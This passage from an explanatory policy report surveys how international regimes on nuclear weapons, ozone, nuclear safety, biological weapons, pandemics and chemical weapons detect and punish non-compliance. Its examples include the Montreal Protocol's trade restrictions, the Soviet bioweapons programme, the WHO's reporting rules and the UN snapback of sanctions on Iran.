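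All three conferences broke down over a single regional issue, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks review conferences should not concentrate on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. His view has some merit, since a failed conference cancels nobody's obligations, inspections continue under separate agreements, and members had failed to agree several times before 2015. But the quarrel over Iran was about the treaty's bargain as well as the region. Iran had accepted inspection and two nuclear-armed states then attacked it, while North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not been attacked. Some governments may conclude that a bomb offers more protection than membership, though Iran is a poor example of a state punished for complying, because it had breached its safeguards obligations.

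### Controlling by withholding

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods and on conditions of sale, and each government then decides on its own exports. Since 1992 they have normally required a state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The Australia Group, which governments formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, does similar work for chemical and biological goods.

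Such groups can delay a weapons programme and make it more expensive, but some sales still get past them. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from companies in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among those most willing and able to stop it. They treat this as a problem of capacity, since even a rich government cannot watch every exporter. From the late 1980s, a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, getting round the controls by having parts made in countries with weak export laws.

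Withholding goods is coercive only if it imposes or threatens a loss, which depends on what the buyer had before. A company that declines to sell centrifuges to a new customer takes nothing away. A supplier coerces a buyer if it cuts off fuel for a reactor already running and offers to resume once the buyer accepts inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for reactors, fuel and military protection, so American pressure on them in the 1970s was coercive even though no troops moved.

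The NPT makes it harder to say whether refusing to supply nuclear technology is coercive, because it promises its members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful technology. Iran and other developing countries argue that a refusal denies them something they are owed. Suppliers answer that the treaty does not entitle anyone to a particular machine, and that it obliges them not to assist a weapons programme. A refusal looks more like a penalty when the buyer has kept its obligations and the suppliers act together, so that it cannot buy elsewhere. Even then, the coercion comes from a group of states, not a central body. Whether buyers can contest the group's decisions is a separate question.

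### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol used both payments and the withholding of benefits. By the 1980s scientists had strong evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A country that stopped making CFCs would protect everyone, including countries that carried on making them and kept their cheap refrigerators.

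The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions and aid to encourage countries to join and comply. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members could avoid these restrictions by showing that they met the same limits. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer members paid their additional costs of switching to substitutes. Donors and recipients each hold seven seats on the committee that runs the fund, so donors cannot set the terms alone.

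A simple model shows how the two measures reinforce each other. Suppose joining costs a state 6 units, after subtracting whatever it gains directly, and each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.1. With *m* members, the outsider does better to join if

0.1 × *m* > 6

which means once more than 60 states are in. At exactly 60 it is indifferent. Now suppose 25 states join for reasons of their own. The restrictions cost each outsider only 2.5 units, so the rest stay out and the treaty stalls. If a fund then pays 4 of the 6 units, joining costs only 2 and the threshold falls to 20 members. The 25 already inside are enough, and every outsider has a reason to join. Each one that does so raises the cost of staying out for the rest.

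Real countries differ, and losing access to the American market hurts far more than losing access to Iceland's. Members must also be willing to maintain the trade restrictions. This was fairly easy with CFCs because chemical companies in member countries welcomed the exclusion of competitors that had not changed their methods. Events broadly followed the model. China and India had held back from the original protocol but joined in 1991 and 1992, after members agreed to the fund. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and the world has since phased out nearly all the chemicals the protocol originally covered.

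In 1996, Downs and colleagues criticized the Montreal Protocol, citing economists who found that it mostly wrote down cuts countries were prepared to make anyway. They also noted that most of the early reductions came before governments ratified it. That criticism fits the first version, which required members to halve their use of CFCs, but it fits less well after 1990, when members agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 2000 and added other chemicals. The commitments became deeper as the payments grew and the trade restrictions took effect, much as Downs and colleagues' own theory predicts. But substitutes were also becoming cheaper, which may have mattered as much as the payments or the restrictions.

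Members also combined help with restrictions when dealing with violators. In 1995 Russia warned that it could not meet the next deadline. The other members helped arrange money to close its factories, but they also restricted its exports of the chemicals over its objections. Detection had an unusual advantage because emissions can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

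The trade restrictions were coercive because they imposed a loss on countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members wrote the restrictions into the treaty in advance, and their own customs officers enforced them, without any international police or inspectorate. A body that controls weapons could do the same if outsiders depend on trade with its members, but a government that regards a weapon as vital to its survival may lose 600 units by joining instead of 6.

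### Nuclear safety and peer review

States that run nuclear power stations mostly want them to be safe, so finding mistakes matters more than deterring cheating. The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986 showed how far the effects of one country's mistakes could spread. Within five months governments agreed on two conventions, one on giving early warning of an accident and another on helping afterwards. Agreement on preventing accidents took longer, because governments did not want foreigners regulating their power stations.

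The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, uses peer review. Every three years, each member writes a report on how it keeps its civil nuclear power plants safe, and the other members read it and send written questions. Officials then meet in Vienna, where each country presents its report to a group of others and answers criticism. At the next meeting, it has to explain what it has done since. The discussions are confidential and nobody can impose a penalty, so the convention relies on members' fear of embarrassment and their wish to learn.

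Operators had already set up their own system of peer review. American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After Chernobyl, operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which began work in 1989. WANO sends a team of experienced staff from other companies to a plant for a few weeks. They observe and interview the plant's staff and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. Their report goes to the operator, not to the public. This makes staff more willing to admit problems, but it leaves the plant's neighbours unable to judge whether anyone has fixed them.

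Companies take part because an accident anywhere damages the whole industry. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, although its own operators had done nothing wrong.

Fukushima was also a failure of peer review. Japan belonged to the convention, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, belonged to WANO. In 2007 a team of foreign regulators had suggested that Japan clarify the roles of its nuclear regulators, but little had changed by 2011. No review had led the company to build defences against a tsunami as high as the one that struck.

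Afterwards WANO's members agreed to a review of each plant at least every four years instead of every six, and to examine design and emergency planning more closely. Governments were more reluctant. The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, proposed that international experts review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years, but member states kept such reviews voluntary. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to set a stricter standard for preventing radioactive releases, which would also have guided upgrades to old plants. The United States, Russia and others opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims. The EU, however, made regular joint reviews compulsory for its own members. Governments' willingness to discuss safety but not accept an expensive obligation is consistent with the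 argument of Downs and colleagues.

There is little direct evidence that peer review reduces accidents. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, became much rarer after 1990, but national regulation, equipment and training improved over the same years. Nearly every operator belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), so there is no comparable group of plants outside it.

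Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether peer review prevents them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without peer review one would occur every 5,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and that peer review halves the rate. The world's reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since the Fukushima accident in 2011. In that time we would expect 1.2 severe accidents without peer review and 0.6 with it. The chance of seeing none would be about 30 per cent without peer review and 55 per cent with it. The absence of severe accidents since Fukushima is therefore only weak evidence that the reviews work, even if they do halve the rate.

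American experience suggests that peer review works better when someone else can punish those who ignore it. In 1987 the US regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The industry's own institute had criticised the plant for years, with little effect. Once the plant was closed and losing money, the institute sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and its top managers soon left. American insurers also consider the institute's ratings when setting premiums. Governments that ignore their peers' questions at the Vienna meetings face no comparable pressure from a regulator or insurer.

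## Biological weapons and pandemics: rules with little power to inspect or punish

Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) do not file yearly declarations, and those that do are not required to answer questions about them. Governments at the Vienna nuclear safety meetings, by comparison, must answer written questions. The international rules on epidemics give the World Health Organization (WHO) a larger role, but it cannot enter a country uninvited or punish a government that hides an outbreak.

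### A ban with a complaints procedure

Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that this wording covers even organisms nobody has discovered yet. The BWC therefore has no list of banned agents to update when someone devises a new one. But a violation depends on what a laboratory's owner intends, which an inspector cannot determine from the germs or toxins alone.

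Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have exchanged yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, defensive research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, under a political commitment that is not part of the treaty. In most years fewer than half of the members have filed a declaration, and in recent years only somewhat more than half have. The BWC's support unit, which gained a fourth post after a 2022 conference, collects the declarations but has no authority to question them.

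A member that suspects another can call a consultative meeting of all the parties, or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts without a Council vote, but only to investigate the alleged *use* of a weapon, and the experts need the host country's permission to enter.

Governments have rarely used these procedures. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spraying a crop pest over the island from an aircraft. After a consultative meeting, the British chairman reported that the members could not reach a definite conclusion.

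Russia went further in 2022, while it was invading Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of working on biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American money. Both governments said the laboratories studied public health. Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs* gives the American account of the consultative meeting that September, where delegations from 89 countries heard both sides. The delegations did not agree on a conclusion either. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council in the treaty's history and proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate.

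On 2 November 2022 the UN Security Council voted on a commission to investigate Russia's accusation that laboratories in Ukraine were part of a biological weapons programme. The commission needed nine votes. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was probably baseless, since UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme, so the Council avoided giving the accusation credibility. But the three vetoes would have blocked the commission even if the evidence had been good. Because no independent team examined the laboratories, Russia could keep repeating the accusation.

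### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the BWC and was one of the three governments named in the treaty as keepers of its official copies. After signing, it enlarged its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which outwardly made medicines and vaccines, to work alongside its military institutes. Estimates put the programme's staff at tens of thousands of people across several dozen sites. The programme continued for about 17 years after the treaty came into force in 1975.

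The first public clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological institute. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States asked for an explanation and got the same answer, but it never complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Foreign scientists argued for years about whether the meat story was true. In the early 1990s, American and Russian researchers were finally able to show that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the institute.

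In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, partly to avoid damaging him or the arms talks then under way. In January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts were evasive, but the experts left convinced that the work was offensive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

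The visits suggest that inspectors can recognise a programme of this size. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could have found it unaided, since Pasechnik had told them where to look. Inspection might also have weakened one motive for the programme, the belief among some Soviet scientists that the United States was cheating too. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of Biopreparat's senior managers, toured former American weapons sites in December 1991, found no weapons work there, and emigrated to the United States the next year.

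No government punished Russia for any of this. Western countries instead funded civilian research by former weapons scientists to keep them from selling their skills. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia's main military biological institutes have stayed closed to foreigners. Gorbachev's and Yeltsin's governments needed Western goodwill. That need may have influenced them more than any penalty the BWC could have contained, and a stronger Soviet government might have denied everything.

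### The protocol the United States rejected

After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret programmes, BWC members asked a group of experts whether verification was feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that some, used together, could make cheating harder. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. In 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, put forward a draft that would have made states declare their defensive programmes and their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random, asked states to clarify odd declarations, and investigated alleged violations.

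On 25 July 2001 the American delegation said it could not support the draft protocol, even with amendments. It argued that a state could evade the protocol by leaving a secret laboratory out of its declarations. It also argued that visits might expose American defences against biological attack and the trade secrets of American drug companies, which had invested heavily in unpatented processes. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

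Many allies thought a modest inspectorate would still have been better than none. But the American objection had some basis. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had run secret defensive projects that came close to the treaty's limits. A government with such projects has real secrets to protect, but its neighbours also have reason to want inspections. This is the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe. Several other governments also had serious objections to the draft, so it might have failed even without American opposition.

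People still disagree about whether anyone can verify a ban on biological weapons. Weapons work overlaps with vaccine research, and a laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample, so inspectors cannot rely on tracking quantities as they do with nuclear material.

Suppose a country has 1,000 suitable laboratories, two of which do weapons work. Inspectors suspect a guilty laboratory 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 5 per cent of the time. On average they will suspect 1.6 guilty laboratories and about 50 innocent ones, so only about one in 32 of the suspected laboratories is guilty. A government could fairly complain about being on a list with so many false suspicions.

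If the inspectors then make a second, independent check with the same accuracy, about 1.3 guilty laboratories and 2.5 innocent ones remain under suspicion, so about a third of the suspicions are right. The figures are invented, and a government that fooled the first team might well fool the second. Still, the example shows why supporters of verification prefer several overlapping checks to one decisive inspection. In Iraq, UN inspectors became suspicious partly because the country had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and they kept asking questions until the official explanations were no longer credible. This took about four years, even with access that no peacetime treaty would give them.

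In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, Lentzos (2025) told a UN committee that members now had an opportunity and a responsibility to modernise the treaty. Her case is more convincing for a large military programme, which has staff, budgets and test sites, than for a few people working in one room.

### A working group and an American proposal

In 2022 BWC members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification among its seven topics. By late November 2026 it had one session left, on 7–11 December. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report by the end of August, counting text agreed only in informal talks. But none of that text counts until they agree on the whole document. On the first day of the August session, some delegates refused to publicly accept paragraphs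 they had accepted in private.

The draft would create one body to advise members on new science and another to help poorer members with equipment and training. On verification, it would only set up another working group, which the treaty's 2027 review conference would have to approve. Delegates disagree about what that group should discuss. In February the United States wanted it to focus on the ban and the destruction of existing weapons. Other governments wanted it to cover every article of the treaty, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes, because they regard Western export controls as a breach of that promise. Some delegates insist that all verification measures should be legally binding, while others would combine binding and voluntary ones.

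The working group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections to its general direction, though the United States has also stood alone on several points. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how Russia's procedural objections had already reduced the annual meeting of members in December 2025 to a single day. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the 2027 conference cannot act on the group's work, the next conference is not due until 2032.

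Members are still debating which threats the treaty should address. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) says new measures should cover attacks on farming and equipment as well as on people.

The United States seemed to change its position on verification in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal had few details, and Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other members to use the political opening instead of scrutinizing them. In October, the United States (2025) expanded the idea in a statement to a UN committee, calling for a "suite" of modern tools for enforcement, verification and implementation.

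The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the American delegation submitted no paper to the working group that December, but held a lunchtime event with a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, and did not connect it with AI. CBW Events took his attendance as a sign of high-level interest. That may be right, but a year after the speech the United States had not explained who would run the system, what data it would use or how other governments could check it. Software might well spot contradictions between a state's declarations, imports and scientific papers, but it would need the declarations that many members do not file, and someone would still have to visit the laboratory.

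### What governments must tell the WHO

Epidemics also spread without anyone intending harm, and then the first need is for quick and honest reporting. The International Health Regulations, which WHO members revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind 196 states. The revised rules work roughly like this:

1. A government that learns of an unusual health event has 48 hours to assess it, using four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unexpected? Could it spread abroad? Might other countries restrict travel or trade?
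2. If the answer to any two is yes, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours.
3. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories. It asks the government to confirm them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.
4. If the event is grave enough, the Director-General can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected state objects.
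5. The Director-General then recommends what governments should do. They may ignore this advice, but if they block travel or trade more than it suggests, they owe the WHO a scientific reason.

Governments have delegated a fair amount of authority here, since one official can declare an emergency without a vote. The declaration can cost a country a lot of trade and tourism, but other governments decide whether to impose that loss. The regulations contain no penalties, and arbitration requires both states to agree.

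### Ebola and COVID-19

Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014. The WHO's Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, blamed the delay partly on the WHO, which it thought was too reluctant to confront governments and unfit to manage an emergency response. The panel also found that nearly a quarter of the WHO's members had restricted travel or taken other steps beyond the organization's advice. It suggested incentives for countries to report outbreaks and disincentives for those that overreact.

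Many countries had also failed to build the laboratories and reporting systems that the regulations required, and most members had missed the original deadline of 2012. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the poorest countries in the world, and a fine would have made it harder for them to build these systems.

On 31 December 2019, the WHO noticed reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, later named COVID-19, and it asked China about them the next day. China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, concluded in 2021 that he could have declared it on 22 January, when his committee first met. The panel was more critical of the response in February, which it called a lost month because most governments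 waited to see what would happen even after the declaration.

Given that finding, penalties could have had only a limited effect. A threat of sanctions might have made Beijing answer sooner, but officials in Wuhan were keeping information from their own superiors as well as from foreigners. Governments elsewhere had the warning and did little with it. The Clark and Sirleaf panel wanted governments to delegate two non-coercive powers to the WHO, rather than impose sanctions: to publish what it knew without a government's approval, and to send experts to an outbreak at short notice.

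The rules may have failed most clearly over the origin of COVID-19, where the WHO could not compel China to share evidence. The WHO's scientific advisers said in June 2025 that China had still not provided early genetic sequences and other records they had requested, so they could not rule out either an animal source or a laboratory accident.

Governments that report honestly can suffer for it. South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within days, many countries banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice.

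Suppose travel bans cost a country 10 units whenever an outbreak becomes known, and a hidden outbreak has a 60 per cent chance of being discovered. A government that reports the outbreak loses 10, while one that stays silent loses 6 on average. A penalty of 7 for discovered concealment would make reporting the better choice, because silence would then cost an average of 0.6 × (10 + 7), or 10.2. Other countries could instead pay an honest reporter 5 units in compensation, which would cut the loss from reporting to 5 and make a penalty unnecessary. Real governments are less calculating, and frightened voters may demand flight bans whatever the rules say, but these incentives could explain why reviewers have asked for rewards more often than punishments.

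### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

WHO members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert. The amendments also set up a way to coordinate funding for poorer countries, and a committee that helps states carry out the rules but has no power to punish. Members did not give the WHO the right to send investigators at short notice. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

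The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, deals mainly with prevention and with who gets vaccines and medicines. A clause meant to reassure people who feared for national sovereignty states that the WHO may not order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. In the agreement's most important bargain, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating drug companies would aim to supply the WHO with 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices.

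This bargain grew out of an earlier dispute over bird flu samples. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing them because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a scheme for pandemic flu under which companies that receive virus samples sign contracts promising something in return. Samples provided leverage because laboratories could refuse to send them, but a genetic sequence is much harder to withhold once it is in a public database.

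Members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and they cannot start signing the agreement until the annex is finished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). They missed their first deadline in May 2026. In July, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that richer countries wanted users to be able to read the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object that nobody could then trace which company owed them vaccines. In September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for developing countries.

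Anne-Claire Amprou, an experienced French diplomat, then returned to help lead the talks, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. She called the November round "remarkably constructive", but it too ended without agreement. It was the ninth since July 2025, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and three more will follow early in 2027. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments promised to finish by May. Sixty states would then have to ratify the agreement before it came into force.

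### How much the rules achieved

The health regulations have made it normal for governments to report outbreaks to a common office, and most do so without being threatened. Governments comply least where the rules are most burdensome, as Downs and colleagues would expect. They have closed borders against advice and put off paying for laboratories. The more promising remedies are money, compensation and independent access to information. Penalties look better suited to a government that keeps withholding evidence after the emergency has passed, though nobody has yet found a way to impose them on a country as powerful as China.

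The BWC is harder to judge. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in limiting the spread of biological weapons, which many people feared would be wider. The treaty has probably also helped to make these weapons shameful. No government today admits to having any, whereas nuclear powers parade their missiles. A state that wanted to restart a programme would have to hide it from most of its own officials.

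But governments may also have little use for such weapons. *Trump-Xi Summit*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, points out that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with other arms. The United States gave up its own in 1969, before there was a treaty. Better defences could make them less useful still. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), sets out a strategy of this kind. In the deterrence calculation, it would lower *G*, the gain from cheating, instead of raising the penalty.

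Investigators have firmly established only three state programmes since 1975: those of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq, which had signed the BWC but not yet ratified it. The total is uncertain because nobody knows how likely a secret programme is to be discovered. If the chance is 75 per cent, three known cases suggest about four programmes in all, and if it is 25 per cent, they suggest about twelve. The chance could be as low as 25 per cent, because all three were exposed by unusual events rather than by the BWC's own procedures. A Soviet scientist defected, Iraq lost a war, and South Africa changed its system of government. A programme in a stable country with loyal scientists might stay hidden for decades.

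Accusations by governments do not make up for the lack of inspections. An American government report in April 2025, summarised by The Washington Times (2025), asserted that North Korea had an offensive biological weapons programme and that Iran still intended to pursue one. The evidence behind such claims is mostly secret, and in 2003 the United States wrongly claimed that Iraq had biological weapons.

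Knowing how many governments have built biological weapons would not show how well the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) works unless we also knew how many would have built them under no treaty, or under a treaty with inspectors. The closest comparison is with chemical weapons, which do have an inspectorate. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after it joined that treaty, while nobody has shown that any state has carried out a biological attack since the BWC came into force. Inspection can hardly have caused this difference. Syria's army could use gas against a rebel-held suburb and see the effect the same day, whereas a disease would not have worked that quickly.

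## Turning a finding into a penalty

In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had attacked a town with the nerve agent sarin three years earlier. A year later the organisation's members took away Syria's vote, which is about the heaviest penalty they can impose by themselves. Anything harsher had to come from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own.

### Who decides at each step

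An IAEA case usually starts when inspectors find something odd, such as uranium dust at a site the state never declared, and ask the government to explain it. Officials then decide how seriously to take the evidence, including intelligence from other governments. Findlay mentions that the secretariat felt obliged to examine Israeli information about Iran's past nuclear work. If the government's answers don't satisfy the Director General, he takes the case to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, the Statute requires it to call on the state to remedy it. The Board must also report the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The report to the Security Council is called a *referral*.

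An OPCW member that suspects another of a violation can ask that state for an explanation, directly or through the Executive Council. The Council can then ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state misses the deadline, the conference of all members can suspend its rights.

| Step | IAEA | OPCW | Where a case can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | The secretariat asks | Another member asks, or the secretariat queries a declaration | The state gives vague answers for years |
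| Finding of non-compliance | The Board, by simple majority | The Executive Council or the conference, by two-thirds | Governments prefer to wait, or protect a friend |
| Demand to put it right | The Board | The Executive Council, with a deadline | The state ignores it |
| Loss of help or rights | The Board can cut off assistance; the General Conference can suspend rights by two-thirds | The conference, by two-thirds, on the Council's recommendation | Too few votes, or a state that doesn't value what it loses |
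| Referral | The Board | The conference, or the Council in urgent cases | The Board or conference puts it off |
| Sanctions or force | The Security Council | The Security Council | Fewer than nine votes, or one veto |

The last step falls under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or authorise force once it decides that a situation threatens peace. The Council doesn't have to do either, and Findlay notes that it sometimes sends a difficult case back to the inspectors and demands more thorough checks, because its members disagree or want time for diplomacy.

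Expelling the offender would be a poor alternative. As Findlay points out, an expelled state no longer feels any pressure from the organisation. North Korea left the IAEA voluntarily in 1994, and the Agency has had few ways to influence it since. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, writes that the OPCW can remove a member, but the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits depriving any party of its membership.

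### What the Security Council did with the IAEA's referrals

The IAEA has made few referrals, and they have had very different results.

| State and year | What the IAEA reported | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret enrichment programme | Condemned Iraq and demanded full disclosure; sweeping sanctions were already in force |
| North Korea, 1993 | Refusal of a special inspection | Asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT; no sanctions |
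| North Korea, 2003 | Expulsion of inspectors | Nothing at first; sanctions in October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Libya, 2004 | A past weapons programme that Libya had renounced | Welcomed Libya's decision |
| Iran, 2006 | Years of undeclared nuclear work | Demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions in four resolutions between 2006 and 2010 |
| Syria, 2011 | An undeclared reactor, which Israel had destroyed | Discussed it in private and took no action |
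| Iran, 2026 | Failure to explain old uranium traces and to allow access | Held a meeting in October; Iran was still refusing access in November |

The Board reported Libya's case for information, not really as an accusation, and praised the government for cooperating. It had done much the same in 1992 with Romania, whose new leaders had asked inspectors to look into the old regime's experiments. Of the other six referrals in the table, only the 2006 referral of Iran has led to new sanctions within a year.

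The strength of the evidence doesn't explain the difference, because the Agency was fairly sure of its case against Syria. But Russia and China had voted against referring Syria. In 2006 both had supported referring Iran, and they went on to vote for sanctions after negotiating milder terms.

### Iran's sanctions and the 2015 deal

The four sanctions resolutions banned most nuclear and missile trade with Iran, froze the assets of people and companies involved, and later stopped most arms sales. The programme continued anyway, growing from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. The restrictions that the United States and the European Union placed on Iran's oil and banks hurt the country most, roughly halving its oil exports in 2012. The UN resolutions gave those governments legal cover and made it easier to persuade others to join, but the heavier coercion came from the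 governments themselves rather than the UN.

Serious negotiations followed in 2013, partly because of sanctions, but also because Iranians had elected a president who wanted a deal and the United States had become willing to accept some enrichment. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stock of enriched uranium and put most of its centrifuges in storage. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

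Security Council Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, also gave inspectors a direct route to the Council. The IAEA's Director General was to report serious concerns to the Board and the Council in parallel, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). This meant the Board could not hold up a warning by failing to agree on it.

Western governments worried that Iran might break the deal after the sanctions had gone, and that Russia or China would then veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators solved this with a clause known as *snapback*:

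1. Any state that is party to the deal tells the Security Council that another has seriously failed to keep it.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, all the old sanctions return.

Under this clause a veto helps whoever wants the sanctions back. Britain, for example, could block the resolution that would keep them lifted. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention also go ahead by default, but three-quarters of a council can vote to stop one. Under the sanctions clause, one government could start the process and any permanent member could ensure that the sanctions returned.

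The deal's first big failure came when the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback. Almost every other member of the Council replied that a government that had left the deal could no longer invoke snapback, and the UN sanctions were not restored.

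### Snapback in use

Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the measure failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September. According to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), they freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

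Russia and China say that none of this was valid. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that, in the Council's debate of September 2026, the Russian delegation argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the matter. The snapback clause can restore a legal obligation without Russia's consent, but it cannot make Russia carry it out.

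It also did nothing to protect the bodies meant to monitor the sanctions. The returning resolutions provided for a panel of experts to report on violations, and a committee of Council members to oversee it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that Russia and China rejected all eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel in April 2026, and that the committee could not work because Council members had not agreed on how to share out such posts, leaving it without a chair. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although 11 members voted for it. Russia had ended the expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in March 2024.

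Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate every veto. It can make a government explain its veto but can't overturn it. At the Assembly's meeting on 1 October, China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and the attacks on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

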